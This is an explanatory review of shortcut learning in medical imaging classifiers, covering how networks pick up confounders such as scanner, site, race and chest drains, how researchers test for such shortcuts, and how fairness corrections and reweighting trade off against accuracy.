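The proof applies to an ideal network with unlimited data. A real network with few training images may pick up an attribute that doesn't help it, and removing the attribute could then improve predictions by reducing overfitting. Jones and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that it matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. The proof also doesn't show how much removing an attribute reduces accuracy, and it has no bearing on whether equal rates are worth having for their own sake.

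The proof is also limited because Y is the recorded label, which may not match whether the patient has the disease. If a hospital has underdiagnosed one group for years, removing traces of group membership can lower a model's score on test data with the same faulty labels. In the proof, the lower score counts as harm, even though patients might be better off.

To test the result, the researchers compared ordinary training with a method that penalises a network if a second network can recognise the attribute from the first network's representation. They tested 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, using five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, with age, sex, race or skin type as the attribute. When they split each dataset at random into training and test images, the penalty lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all 11 combinations.

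The proof does not cover the case where the association disappears after training. Discarding X_A is then the right aim, but making the representation independent of the attribute may also remove much of X_Z. Whether removal helps depends on how well a network can separate X_A from X_Z, which researchers have studied in some detail for patient traits.

### Recognising race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, not as genetic ancestry. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and it stayed high on data from other hospitals. Radiologists had generally assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

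The researchers then tried to explain how the models recognised race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, the diagnoses recorded for the X-rays reached at most 0.61, and age and breast density together reached 0.61 for mammograms. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and build had an AUC of about 0.65. One-ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole image, and networks could still recognise race after filtering had removed all visible anatomy. Covering a marker or a particular organ would therefore not hide race.

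These checks rule out the listed variables as a full explanation, but they don't rule out other variables. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers attribute what success the models had in predicting race to known confounders that differ between racial groups. The two studies used different kinds of image, so both results could be correct. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

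### Encoding a trait and using it

Gichoya and colleagues also found that they could predict race from the representation of a network trained only to detect disease. They concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues explain why being able to predict race from a network's representation can't show that the network uses race to detect disease.

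The test freezes a trained disease network, replaces its last layer and trains the new layer to predict race. But the new layer can combine the network's features in a way that the original layer never did. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, u and v, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Disease depends on u + v and race on u − v. The new layer can predict race perfectly, but the sum carries no information about the difference, so the disease prediction doesn't depend on race. Glocker and colleagues consider such a model potentially safe. A model is worrying when its disease prediction is itself correlated with race.

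A difference in error rates between racial groups doesn't prove that a model uses race. In the CheXpert data, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients, and 33% of their X-rays showed pleural effusion, compared with 41% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to balance the racial groups by size, age and disease prevalence. The gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

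In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (June 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues measured whether networks encode patient characteristics separately from whether classifiers use them. They ran 230,697 X-rays from the Boston archive through six large pretrained networks, none of which had trained on that archive. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of the representation that the characteristic predicts linearly, then retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings. The drop in AUC shows how much the classifier had used the characteristic.

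| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it | Average drop in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

How much the model used a characteristic was much more closely related to how strongly that characteristic was associated with the finding than to how strongly the model encoded it, as one would expect of a classifier trained to lower its loss. Heart failure can cause fluid around the lungs, so its influence on predictions of that fluid isn't necessarily a fault. The average difference in AUC between racial groups was 0.069, dozens of times larger than the drop from removing race, so the difference probably has other causes. Kim and colleagues link it to differences in how common the findings are in each group.

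The subtraction removed only linear traces. A more flexible network could still predict sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91) from what remained. When the researchers erased five of the characteristics by a nonlinear method, heart failure and age still mattered most, and sex and race mattered least. However, all the data came from one hospital. A classifier trained where race and disease are more strongly associated might use race more.

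### When recognition does harm

The harm a trait can do also depends on how easily networks can recognise it. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) first reported the experiment described earlier, in which altering one group's labels significantly lowered accuracy only where networks could easily recognise the group.

Using group information can be harmful when the labels miss more disease in one group than in another. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of patients with similar ambiguous X-rays, and 60% of these patients in each group have the disease. The labels miss a quarter of the cases in one group. A model that can tell the groups apart learns a probability of 45% for the mislabelled group and 60% for the other. With a cut-off of 50%, it misses the disease in the mislabelled group only. A model that can't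 tell the groups apart learns 52.5% for everyone and reports the disease in both.

If the labels miss half of the disease instead of a quarter, the model that can't separate the groups gives everyone 45% and misses the disease in both. An auditor who compares the groups would find no difference, even though the labelling errors in one group now cause missed disease in the other. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker therefore warn that comparisons between groups may not detect bias when the groups are hard to recognise.

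They also applied the frozen-network test to their models. Models trained on the altered labels encoded more about the group where the images revealed more about it, but those trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. This suggests that the networks encoded the group because doing so helped them predict the faulty labels. The original labels may also be faulty, since nobody had checked them against a better standard.

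### Does a correction survive a change of hospital?

The same property affects whether removing a trait helps after conditions change. Jones and colleagues made three biased versions of each of their datasets by altering the data for half of the diseased patients in one group. They blurred these patients' images in one version, dropped the patients from another and labelled them as healthy in the third. They then trained networks with and without removing the trait and tested both on unaltered data.

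Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias came from blurred images and the group was easy to recognise. When the groups were hard to recognise, it substantially lowered accuracy for both, perhaps because the features that reveal the group overlap with those that reveal the disease. These biases were artificial. Real ones are harder to study because a proper test needs a biased training set and an unbiased test set, and anyone with enough unbiased data could train on that instead.

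Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested corrections on images from other hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston archive, covering three diseases and the label "no finding", and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections. They measured fairness as the difference between groups in how often a model made the more dangerous error, classifying a sick patient as healthy. In ordinary models, this difference reached 30 percentage points between age groups.

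On held-out images from Boston, several corrections reduced the differences with little loss of AUC. But equal error rates can conflict with accurate probabilities. The patch-only model in the earlier example has the same error rates on both scanners, but at the first hospital its score for a patch is too low for portable scans and far too high for fixed ones. For "no finding", Yang and colleagues also found that models with more equal error rates across groups had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how accurate their probabilities were.

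A model's fairness in Boston was also a poor predictor of its fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of task and trait examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on outside data, and in three others the relationship was positive but weak. Accuracy transferred much more reliably. In a separate example, a model trained at Stanford had almost equal error rates for men and women there. In Boston, the rate at which it wrongly cleared sick patients rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a gap that a correction at Stanford could not have removed.

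Developers usually have to choose a model before they have data from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared ways of making this choice across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and trait. On average, the models whose representations contained the least information about the trait were fairer on outside data than the models with the smallest fairness gap on the Boston data. A method that removes information about the trait during training also did best on average.

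The futility result doesn't rule this out, because its proof concerns test data that match the training data, and these test data didn't. Jones and colleagues also found removal most useful when traits are easy to recognise, as they are in chest X-rays. The two studies also measured different things. The gap between groups can shrink because the group that was ahead gets worse results, which researchers call levelling down. Yang and colleagues limited this risk by considering only models whose overall AUC was close to the best.

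Yang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues. In Boston, Yang and colleagues found that models which encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples they report. Kim and colleagues found that a model's use of race did not correspond to its racial gap, and that removing heart failure, another heart condition and age left the gaps between sexes and age groups unchanged. But Yang and colleagues trained whole networks and compared error rates at a cut-off, while Kim and colleagues used frozen networks and compared AUCs. A trait can shift one group's scores across a cut-off without changing how well the model ranks patients within that group.

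### Judging a particular case

Whether a model should use a piece of information depends partly on whether its association with the disease will hold where the model is used. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer everywhere, but race often stands in for circumstances such as income, whose link with disease varies between places and over time. Yang and colleagues suggest matching a model's reliance on a trait to the trait's effect on the disease, and letting those who deploy the model decide whether to use race as a proxy. The matching requires an estimate of the effect, which a hospital may not have.

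It also matters whether the user already knows the information. A dementia specialist knows the patient's age, so a score that includes age is useful only if the specialist is aware of that and doesn't adjust for age again. Software that sorts a queue of unread scans has no such user, so it may reasonably use the fact that a scan is urgent, unless the hospital already sorts by urgency.

Finally, the case against a model is stronger if it fails the patients it was meant to help. A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains may pass the test of persistence, but it misses untreated patients and doesn't help the doctor who placed the drain. Unequal accuracy alone doesn't prove that a model is at fault, because a disease can be harder to see in one group for biological reasons, as *No Fair Lunch* points out.

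## How can one tell that a model relies on a shortcut?

Some tests for shortcuts need only a dataset and its records, while others need a trained model or dozens of retrained ones. Most tests can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for.

### Auditing the data before training

An attribute can become a shortcut when it predicts the label and a network can recognise it in the image. Developers can measure both conditions before they train a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a procedure that does this for every attribute recorded in a dataset.

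They call the first measurement utility. It is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, with uncertainty written as H:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

At the invented hospital with two scanners, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.76 bits if the scanner is unknown and 0.61 bits on average if it is known. The scanner's utility is the difference, 0.15 bits. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale this value so that an attribute identical to the label scores 1, and they correct it for chance.

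The second measurement, detectability, is the mutual information between the attribute's true values and a network's predictions of them from the image. The researchers split the data into several parts and predict the attribute in each part with a network trained on the others.

A network could seem to detect the scanner when it only detects pneumonia, which is more common on portable scans. The researchers therefore train separate networks on diseased and healthy patients if the disease affects the image (an anticausal task). They skip this step if the image determines the label (a causal task), because the label may then be a collider.

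They applied G-AUDIT to the ISIC 2019 skin dataset, leaving out images with missing attributes. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

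An audit limited to patient traits would have missed the top three attributes. An image's height and width have no medical meaning, but they can reveal the camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have detected the original size from other traces.

To find out how much damage a utility as small as 0.05 could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and varied how often it agreed with the diagnosis. They trained a model on each version and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities in the table, the AUC could fall by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark is perfectly detectable and its association with the disease reverses. The loss should be smaller if the association just disappeared.

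They also audited records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, where the task was to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature stored as a negative number. Some attributes could again lower the AUC by up to 0.2 in the worst case.

The third dataset contained 5,201 excerpts from medical notes, labelled for stigmatising language. In two of its three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that recognised the specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

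A high score on both measures shows only that a model could use the attribute. A genuine sign of disease would also score highly. If somebody had recorded the white patch at the invented hospital, its utility would be 0.29 bits, almost twice the scanner's. Deciding which attributes are legitimate therefore takes medical knowledge. A low score rules out an attribute only on its own, because two attributes can be informative together even if neither is informative alone.

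The audit also can't detect anything that nobody recorded. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have detected chest drains automatically, but somebody would have had to label the drains first. For recorded attributes, *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that the approach works. It compares an earlier version of the audit with the results of hundreds of trained models, and reports that the audit reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts that biased the models.

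### Beer, beans and knees

When an attribute was not recorded, researchers can instead use a negative control, in which they train a network to predict something the image should not reveal. If the network succeeds, the data must contain an indirect route to the label.

A team at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, and numbered over 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

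One possible shortcut is the clinic where the X-ray was taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had already identified the clinical centre from these knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy, and patients and their outcomes differed between centres. In the later study, networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove such cues had little success. According to Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, a model that can't learn one cue will "instead learn another it previously ignored" (Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*).

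The networks may have partly relied on the knee itself, because X-rays can reveal a person's age, sex and build, which may be related to diet. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks relied only on differences between machines and clinics. But it does show that an AUC of about 0.7 on these images is weak evidence that a condition visibly affects the knee.

According to Health Imaging, the researchers caution that a network that can learn a variable won't necessarily use it in another task. Failing to predict bean-eating would prove even less, because bean-eating might be unrelated to the clinic in a dataset where arthritis is closely related to the clinic.

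### Hiding the anatomy

Another control keeps the real diagnosis as the label but hides the part of the image that should reveal it, as Bissoto and colleagues did with skin lesions. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mask of truth* with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out along their outline, and on images with a black rectangle over the whole lung area. Two further versions of the images showed only the outlined lungs or only the area inside the rectangle.

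Even with a rectangle over the lungs blacked out, networks had an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident found only 2 of the 35 findings in a sample of images without lungs. The networks were evidently using information that a doctor would not use or could not see.

The researchers also tested the network trained on full images. Its AUC for effusion was 0.86 with the lungs blacked out and 0.47 with only the outlined lungs visible. These scores don't necessarily show that the network relied on a shortcut, because the fluid collects around the lungs and the outline may have cut it away. When the network could see the whole rectangle around the lungs, its AUC was 0.91. The black rectangle may also have helped the network detect effusion, because its size follows that of the visible lungs, which fluid can reduce.

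The same test initially gave a reassuring result on photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone, but 0.44 with a rectangle over the disc, no better than guessing. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only. The AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so the network was very sensitive to size, although the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

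Masking can therefore miss a shortcut inside the relevant anatomy. As with the skin lesions, training a network on masked images also doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on the surroundings.

### Stratified and matched test sets

To find out what a trained model uses, developers can start by calculating its AUC separately for each value of a suspected confounder. At the hospital with two scanners, the model that uses both the patch and the scanner has an AUC of 0.92 overall but only 0.85 within each scanner's images, so the scanner accounts for the 0.07 difference.

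With several confounders, most of these groups become too small to measure. A matched test set, like the one for hip fractures, avoids this by keeping the patients together. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Choose the variables to match, such as scanner, department, order priority, age and sex. A data audit and a causal diagram can suggest candidates. Leave out signs of the disease itself, because matching on them would remove what the model is supposed to detect.
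2. Take only patients who were not in the training data, and keep one image from each.
3. For each diseased patient, pick an unused healthy patient with the same scanner, department, priority and sex, and the closest age. If exact matches are scarce, use a distance that combines all the variables.
4. Drop diseased patients who have no acceptable match, and report how many there were and how they differed from the rest.
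5. Check the matching by training a simple model to predict the disease from the matched variables alone. Its AUC on held-out pairs should be about 0.5.
6. Build a comparison set from the same diseased patients and an equal number of randomly chosen healthy ones. Run the unchanged model on both sets and compare the AUCs, with confidence intervals.

At the invented hospital, 400 patients with portable scans and 40 with fixed scans have pneumonia. Matching on the scanner keeps the same numbers of healthy patients, 400 of the 600 with portable scans and 40 of the 960 with fixed scans. After matching, the AUC of a model that recognises only the scanner falls from 0.76 to 0.50. The AUC of the model that uses both the patch and the scanner falls from 0.92 to 0.85, and that of the model that uses only the patch stays at 0.85.

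In real data, a drop in performance on matched controls may have a cause other than a shortcut. Controls who match the diseased patients on department and urgency often have another illness. Heart failure, for example, may make the lungs look cloudy, so even a model that uses only the lungs would be worse at distinguishing these controls from pneumonia patients. Having radiologists read both the matched and unmatched sets would show how much harder the matched cases are.

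If the AUC doesn't drop, the matched variables probably contribute little to the model's ranking, but unrecorded variables could still affect it, as with the hip-fracture model from Adelaide.

### What an external test adds

An external test doesn't require a list of suspected confounders, so it can reveal shortcuts nobody anticipated. It misses any shortcut that also works at the new hospital, as portable scans and chest drains often do.

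A poor external result also doesn't establish that a model relied on a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues' PadChest networks all transferred poorly to full images from the NIH. Those trained on images with the lungs masked out had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest. But those trained on only the lungs did little better, at 0.51 to 0.67, and those trained on full images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. The networks trained on masked images were also being tested on unmasked ones for the first time, which may have lowered their scores.

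### Making a network encode more or less age

An external test also can't show whether information that a network encodes affects its decisions. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* by changing how strongly networks encoded a trait and measuring whether their errors changed with it.

One chest X-ray study used networks with two outputs, one for effusion and one for the patient's age, that share most of their layers. During training, errors in the age prediction adjust the shared layers, and the researchers multiplied this adjustment by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode more about age, and a negative one pushes them to discard that information. The researchers trained five networks at each of 25 factors.

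They then used the frozen-network test to measure how much each network encoded about age. They measured its unfairness by how much its true and false positive rates varied with age. If the networks that encode more about age are consistently less fair, the encoding is probably a cause of the unfairness.

The experiment used the original NIH archive and two altered versions, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion and one with that difference removed. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks that encoded more about age were less fair.

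| Training data | Age difference | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | under 0.001 |
| Balanced | removed | −0.12 | 0.22 |

Measuring only how well the networks encoded age would have been misleading. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life for those trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on biased data.

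The researchers also found a correlation of 0.47 between how strongly networks that detect an enlarged heart encoded race and how unfair they were. Some of these networks were fairer than the ordinary ones and had just as high an AUC.

In the data for a skin model, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model's performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. But the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was only 0.18 (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning didn't appear to be the cause. This is fairly weak evidence against a shortcut, because 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they accepted as a sign of one in the original X-ray data. A small effect remains possible, though a strong one seems unlikely.

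They also define a shortcut more narrowly than usual, as an effect of a trait that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. A scanner shortcut that harmed patients of every age equally would pass a test of fairness by age. The method requires the training data and many rounds of training, so a hospital can't use it to test a finished model it has bought.

### Heatmaps

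Making a heatmap takes only one trained model and one image, which probably explains much of its popularity. Some methods calculate the heatmap from the network's gradients, which measure how small changes inside the network would affect its output. Others, including the version of SHAP that Sourget and colleagues used, cover parts of the image and measure how the model's score changes. Sourget and colleagues chose SHAP because it had performed better than gradient-based methods on images with shortcuts in an earlier comparison.

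SHAP revealed one shortcut that a doctor could understand. The network used pacemakers, as well as the heart itself, as evidence of an enlarged heart. When the lungs were covered, the SHAP maps emphasised the edges of the image, and the researchers could not identify why.

Heatmaps are less useful for shortcuts that have no particular location. Scanner noise, for example, affects the whole image, so no region needs to stand out. A heatmap can also highlight the right place when the network uses the wrong feature there. On the retinal images, SHAP emphasised the optic disc, but the network may have been responding to its size. The bean predictions also came with heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious.

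Heatmaps can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a shortcut, as they did with the printed markers on limb X-rays. It is therefore best to treat a suspicious heatmap as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by changing the highlighted feature, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between COVID-19 images.

### Comparing the heatmaps of three models

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, try to replace the inspection of individual heatmaps with a statistical test called OSCAR. To test whether a model uses the patient's sex as a shortcut, they compare it with a baseline trained for the same diagnosis on data where sex and disease are nearly unrelated, and with a model that predicts sex.

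To compare a diagnostic model with a sex model, researchers make a heatmap of each test image with both models and a baseline model. They divide each heatmap into regions and rank the regions by importance. Each model's profile consists of the median rank of each region across all images. A partial correlation then measures how similar the diagnostic and sex models' profiles are after accounting for what each shares with the baseline's profile.

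One experiment used 10,000 CheXpert images, selected so that almost all the women had effusion and almost all the men did not. Only 50 images broke this pattern. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, and it fell towards zero as the training data included more exceptions. The AUC for predicting sex from the first design's representation barely changed, at 0.924 for the most biased data and 0.909 for balanced data. At least in that design, OSCAR therefore responded to something that a test of whether the representation encodes sex would have missed.

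The method assumes that a region covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient's image. It needs a record of the suspected trait and enough exceptions to train the baseline. The researchers' second experiment, on brain scans, had too few patients in some groups to balance the data fully. If the baseline uses the shortcut, accounting for the baseline may hide the problem. Faults in the heatmaps also affect OSCAR's results, and Achara and colleagues describe its evidence as correlational.

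Its p-values may also be too small. The researchers compute them by shuffling the regions, which treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions in a smooth heatmap tend to have similar ranks.

### Counterfactual tests

A more direct test changes the suspected feature and leaves everything else alone. Winkler and colleagues did this by photographing the same moles with and without ink. For most acquisition signatures, this test would require scanning each patient again at another hospital, so researchers train a model to estimate what would have changed.

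Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, applied this idea to the network's representation instead of the image. They studied brain scans of 426 people with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy people from nine sites. They trained a causal generative model, which learns how variables such as site and sex affect the representation, and used it to remove one variable at a time. Removing site lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of more than a third of its margin above chance, whereas removing sex changed the AUC by only 0.004.

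The accuracy of these figures depends on the generative model and the causal diagram behind it. Suppose some sites recruited patients with more advanced Parkinson's disease. Site and severity would then be entangled in the representation, so removing site information might also remove some information about severity, which would make the shortcut look larger than it is. Removing site information incompletely would make it look smaller. Xing and colleagues had a similar problem with their generated X-rays.

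The tiny change for sex shows that the classifier could rank these patients almost as well without it. Individual scores might still have changed. Counting how many predictions change, as Xing and colleagues did, would help detect this. Researchers can also train models on counterfactual images to remove shortcuts.

### Datasets with a known shortcut

Researchers can't easily judge these methods on ordinary data, because they don't know which shortcuts a model has learned. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) provides breast MRI data with shortcuts built in. The scans come from over 900 patients with breast cancer at one hospital, and the task is to tell slices with a tumour from slices without one.

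To build in a shortcut, they selected the training and validation slices so that a chosen feature always matched the label. For example, all slices with a tumour came from scanners with a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla, and all slices without one came from 3-tesla scanners. The test slices came from other patients and were not selected this way. The table shows the accuracy of two network designs, a ResNet and a vision transformer.

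| Feature tied to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% / 76% | 77% / 81% |
| Type of surgery | 70% / 75% | 74% / 77% |
| Menopause | 85% / 71% | 71% / 69% |
| Ethnicity | 85% / 81% | 72% / 71% |
| Field strength | 99% / 99% | 52% / 55% |
| Image turned upside down | 100% / 100% | 52% / 52% |

Won and colleagues repeated the last two experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results. They say that people can't tell the two field strengths apart by eye, so looking at the images would not have revealed the problem. The test revealed it, even though every scan came from the same hospital, because the test data did not contain the association.

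Ethnicity may have had a weaker effect because it is harder for networks to recognise in these images. The ethnicity experiment also had only 200 training patients, so the results are not fully comparable. In all these datasets the feature matches the label perfectly, which is rare in practice, so a method that detects field strength here might still miss a feature that is only partly associated with the label.

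Detection methods can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) compares 12 of them on artificial representations with shortcuts of known strength. Three methods reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five detected the weakest shortcut, so this rule would have missed it. Because the framework analyzes representations, the detectors may also agree about information that a classifier never uses.

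### What standards and regulators ask for

Current checklists partly address how to detect shortcuts. TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging their risk of bias. According to *Clinical Performance and Implementation of AI-Enabled Paediatric Ophthalmic Screening*, the checks in PROBAST+AI include leaks between training and test data, the handling of missing values, external validation and calibration. That review also uses criteria for diagnostic AI that cover whether developers separated the data by patient and measured performance in subgroups.

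*State of abdominal CT datasets* found no established checklist for assessing the quality of public medical image datasets used to train AI, so it adapted one from existing tools.

Regulators ask for similar evidence. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices report performance in relevant subgroups. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. Neither requires a matched test set, a masking test or a negative control.

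A pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains could do well on much of this evidence unless one of the chosen subgroups was patients without a drain.

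## What removes a shortcut, and at what cost?

If a shortcut doesn't predict the disease in the training data, using it won't help a model fit that data. Developers can sometimes collect such data. If they already have a biased dataset, they can give some images more weight, penalise the network for recognising the confounder, retrain part of the network or add artificial images. Most of these remedies lower accuracy wherever the shortcut still predicts the disease, as we would expect from the proof about removing scanner information. They are worthwhile if conditions may change, or if the shortcut doesn't work for the patients who most need the model.

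### Collecting better data

Sick and healthy patients should enter the dataset through the same process: the same hospitals, machines and months, and the same reason for the examination. One way to arrange this is to include everyone examined for a suspected disease and use a later test to determine who has it. This method acts on many confounders at once, and nobody has to record them or even know what they are.

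Collecting data through a common process takes time and usually yields a smaller dataset. The COVID-19 model trained on one Michigan hospital system had a modest internal AUC, but it held up on outside data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also cite evidence that careful data selection can improve performance on outside images even when it leaves a smaller dataset. But a common process doesn't remove traces that result from the disease. Patients with a pneumothorax will still have chest drains more often than other patients on the same ward.

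The aim is to examine sick and healthy people in the same way while keeping the dataset as a whole varied. Dockès and colleagues warn against recruiting very homogeneous groups, a common practice in clinical research. They give the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans, where the data included only smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. A model trained on those scans could mistake another lung disease for cancer.

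Covering or cropping markers takes little work and needs no record of which images have them, provided developers treat every image the same way. If they put a black box only where they find a marker, the box becomes a new marker. Covering the markers on limb X-rays didn't lower the AUC, so the method doesn't necessarily hurt performance. However, it works only for shortcuts with a known location. Networks could still identify the source of chest X-rays after researchers had cropped them and covered the corners.

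Harmonisation is meant to make images from different scanners look alike, for example by matching their brightness or colours. Some methods instead subtract each scanner's or hospital's average from every feature. Dockès and colleagues point out that harmonisation is never perfect, and that subtracting site effects often makes a model generalise worse, because a site's average also reflects how ill its patients are.

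In the invented hospital with two scanners, a white patch appears in 38% of portable scans and 13% of fixed ones. If we code a patch as 1 and no patch as 0, then subtract each scanner's average, a patch counts for 0.62 on a portable scan and 0.87 on a fixed one. Yet a patch is much stronger evidence of pneumonia on the portable scan. Ranking patients by the corrected value lowers the AUC from 0.85 to 0.78.

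Better labels can direct training towards the disease. The Siemens algorithm with more outlines of the collapsed lung did far better on patients without a tube, and the commercial detector trained to recognise drains as a separate finding showed no large gap. Both results could have other explanations, and outlining thousands of lungs takes a lot of expert time. Still, only better labels can fix the problem when the original labels are biased, because the methods below all treat the recorded diagnosis as correct.

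### Reweighting

If the data can't be collected again, developers can give each training image a weight that makes the diagnosis y and the confounder a independent:

w = P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if the diagnosis and the confounder were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. At the invented hospital, 22% of the 2,000 images show pneumonia and half come from each scanner. For a portable scan with pneumonia, the weight is 0.22 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.55.

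| | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, pneumonia | 400 | 0.55 | 220 |
| Portable, no pneumonia | 600 | 1.3 | 780 |
| Fixed, pneumonia | 40 | 5.5 | 220 |
| Fixed, no pneumonia | 960 | 0.81 | 780 |

During training, the loss for each image is multiplied by its weight. With the weights applied, pneumonia accounts for 22% of the images from each scanner, so the scanner no longer helps to predict it. A model trained this way assigns a 69% chance of pneumonia to an image with a patch from either scanner, which is correct at the second hospital. At the first hospital, the model makes 244 errors instead of 180.

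Reweighting also adds noise. The 40 fixed-scanner images with pneumonia now carry as much total weight as the 400 portable ones, so the peculiarities of those 40 patients have a large influence. A standard approximation, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted images would give the same precision. For the 440 images with pneumonia, this is 440² / 1,331, or about 145. The 1,560 images without pneumonia lose very little precision, because their weights are all close to 1.

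The problem gets worse as the rare combination gets rarer. If only 4 of the 1,000 fixed-scanner images showed pneumonia, each would get a weight of about 50, and the 404 images with pneumonia would carry only as much information as about 16. If there were none, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no image to weight. The COVID-19 datasets with one source for sick patients and another for healthy ones had this problem. Dockès and colleagues similarly note that no weighting can make a heart-failure dataset that contains only men represent women.

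The formula is a special case of importance weighting, which weights each example by its probability in the population where the model will be used divided by its probability in the training data. Here the intended population is one where scanner and pneumonia are unrelated. Developers therefore need a record of the confounder for every training image and some idea of the intended population.

Developers can also draw images with rare combinations more often instead of weighting them (oversampling, or rebalancing), but a large network may then memorise these few images. Weighting has a similar problem. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that performance under weighted training got worse on several datasets as training continued, so they also reported results from stopping early. This is probably because once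 a network fits every training image closely, there is little loss left for the weights to multiply.

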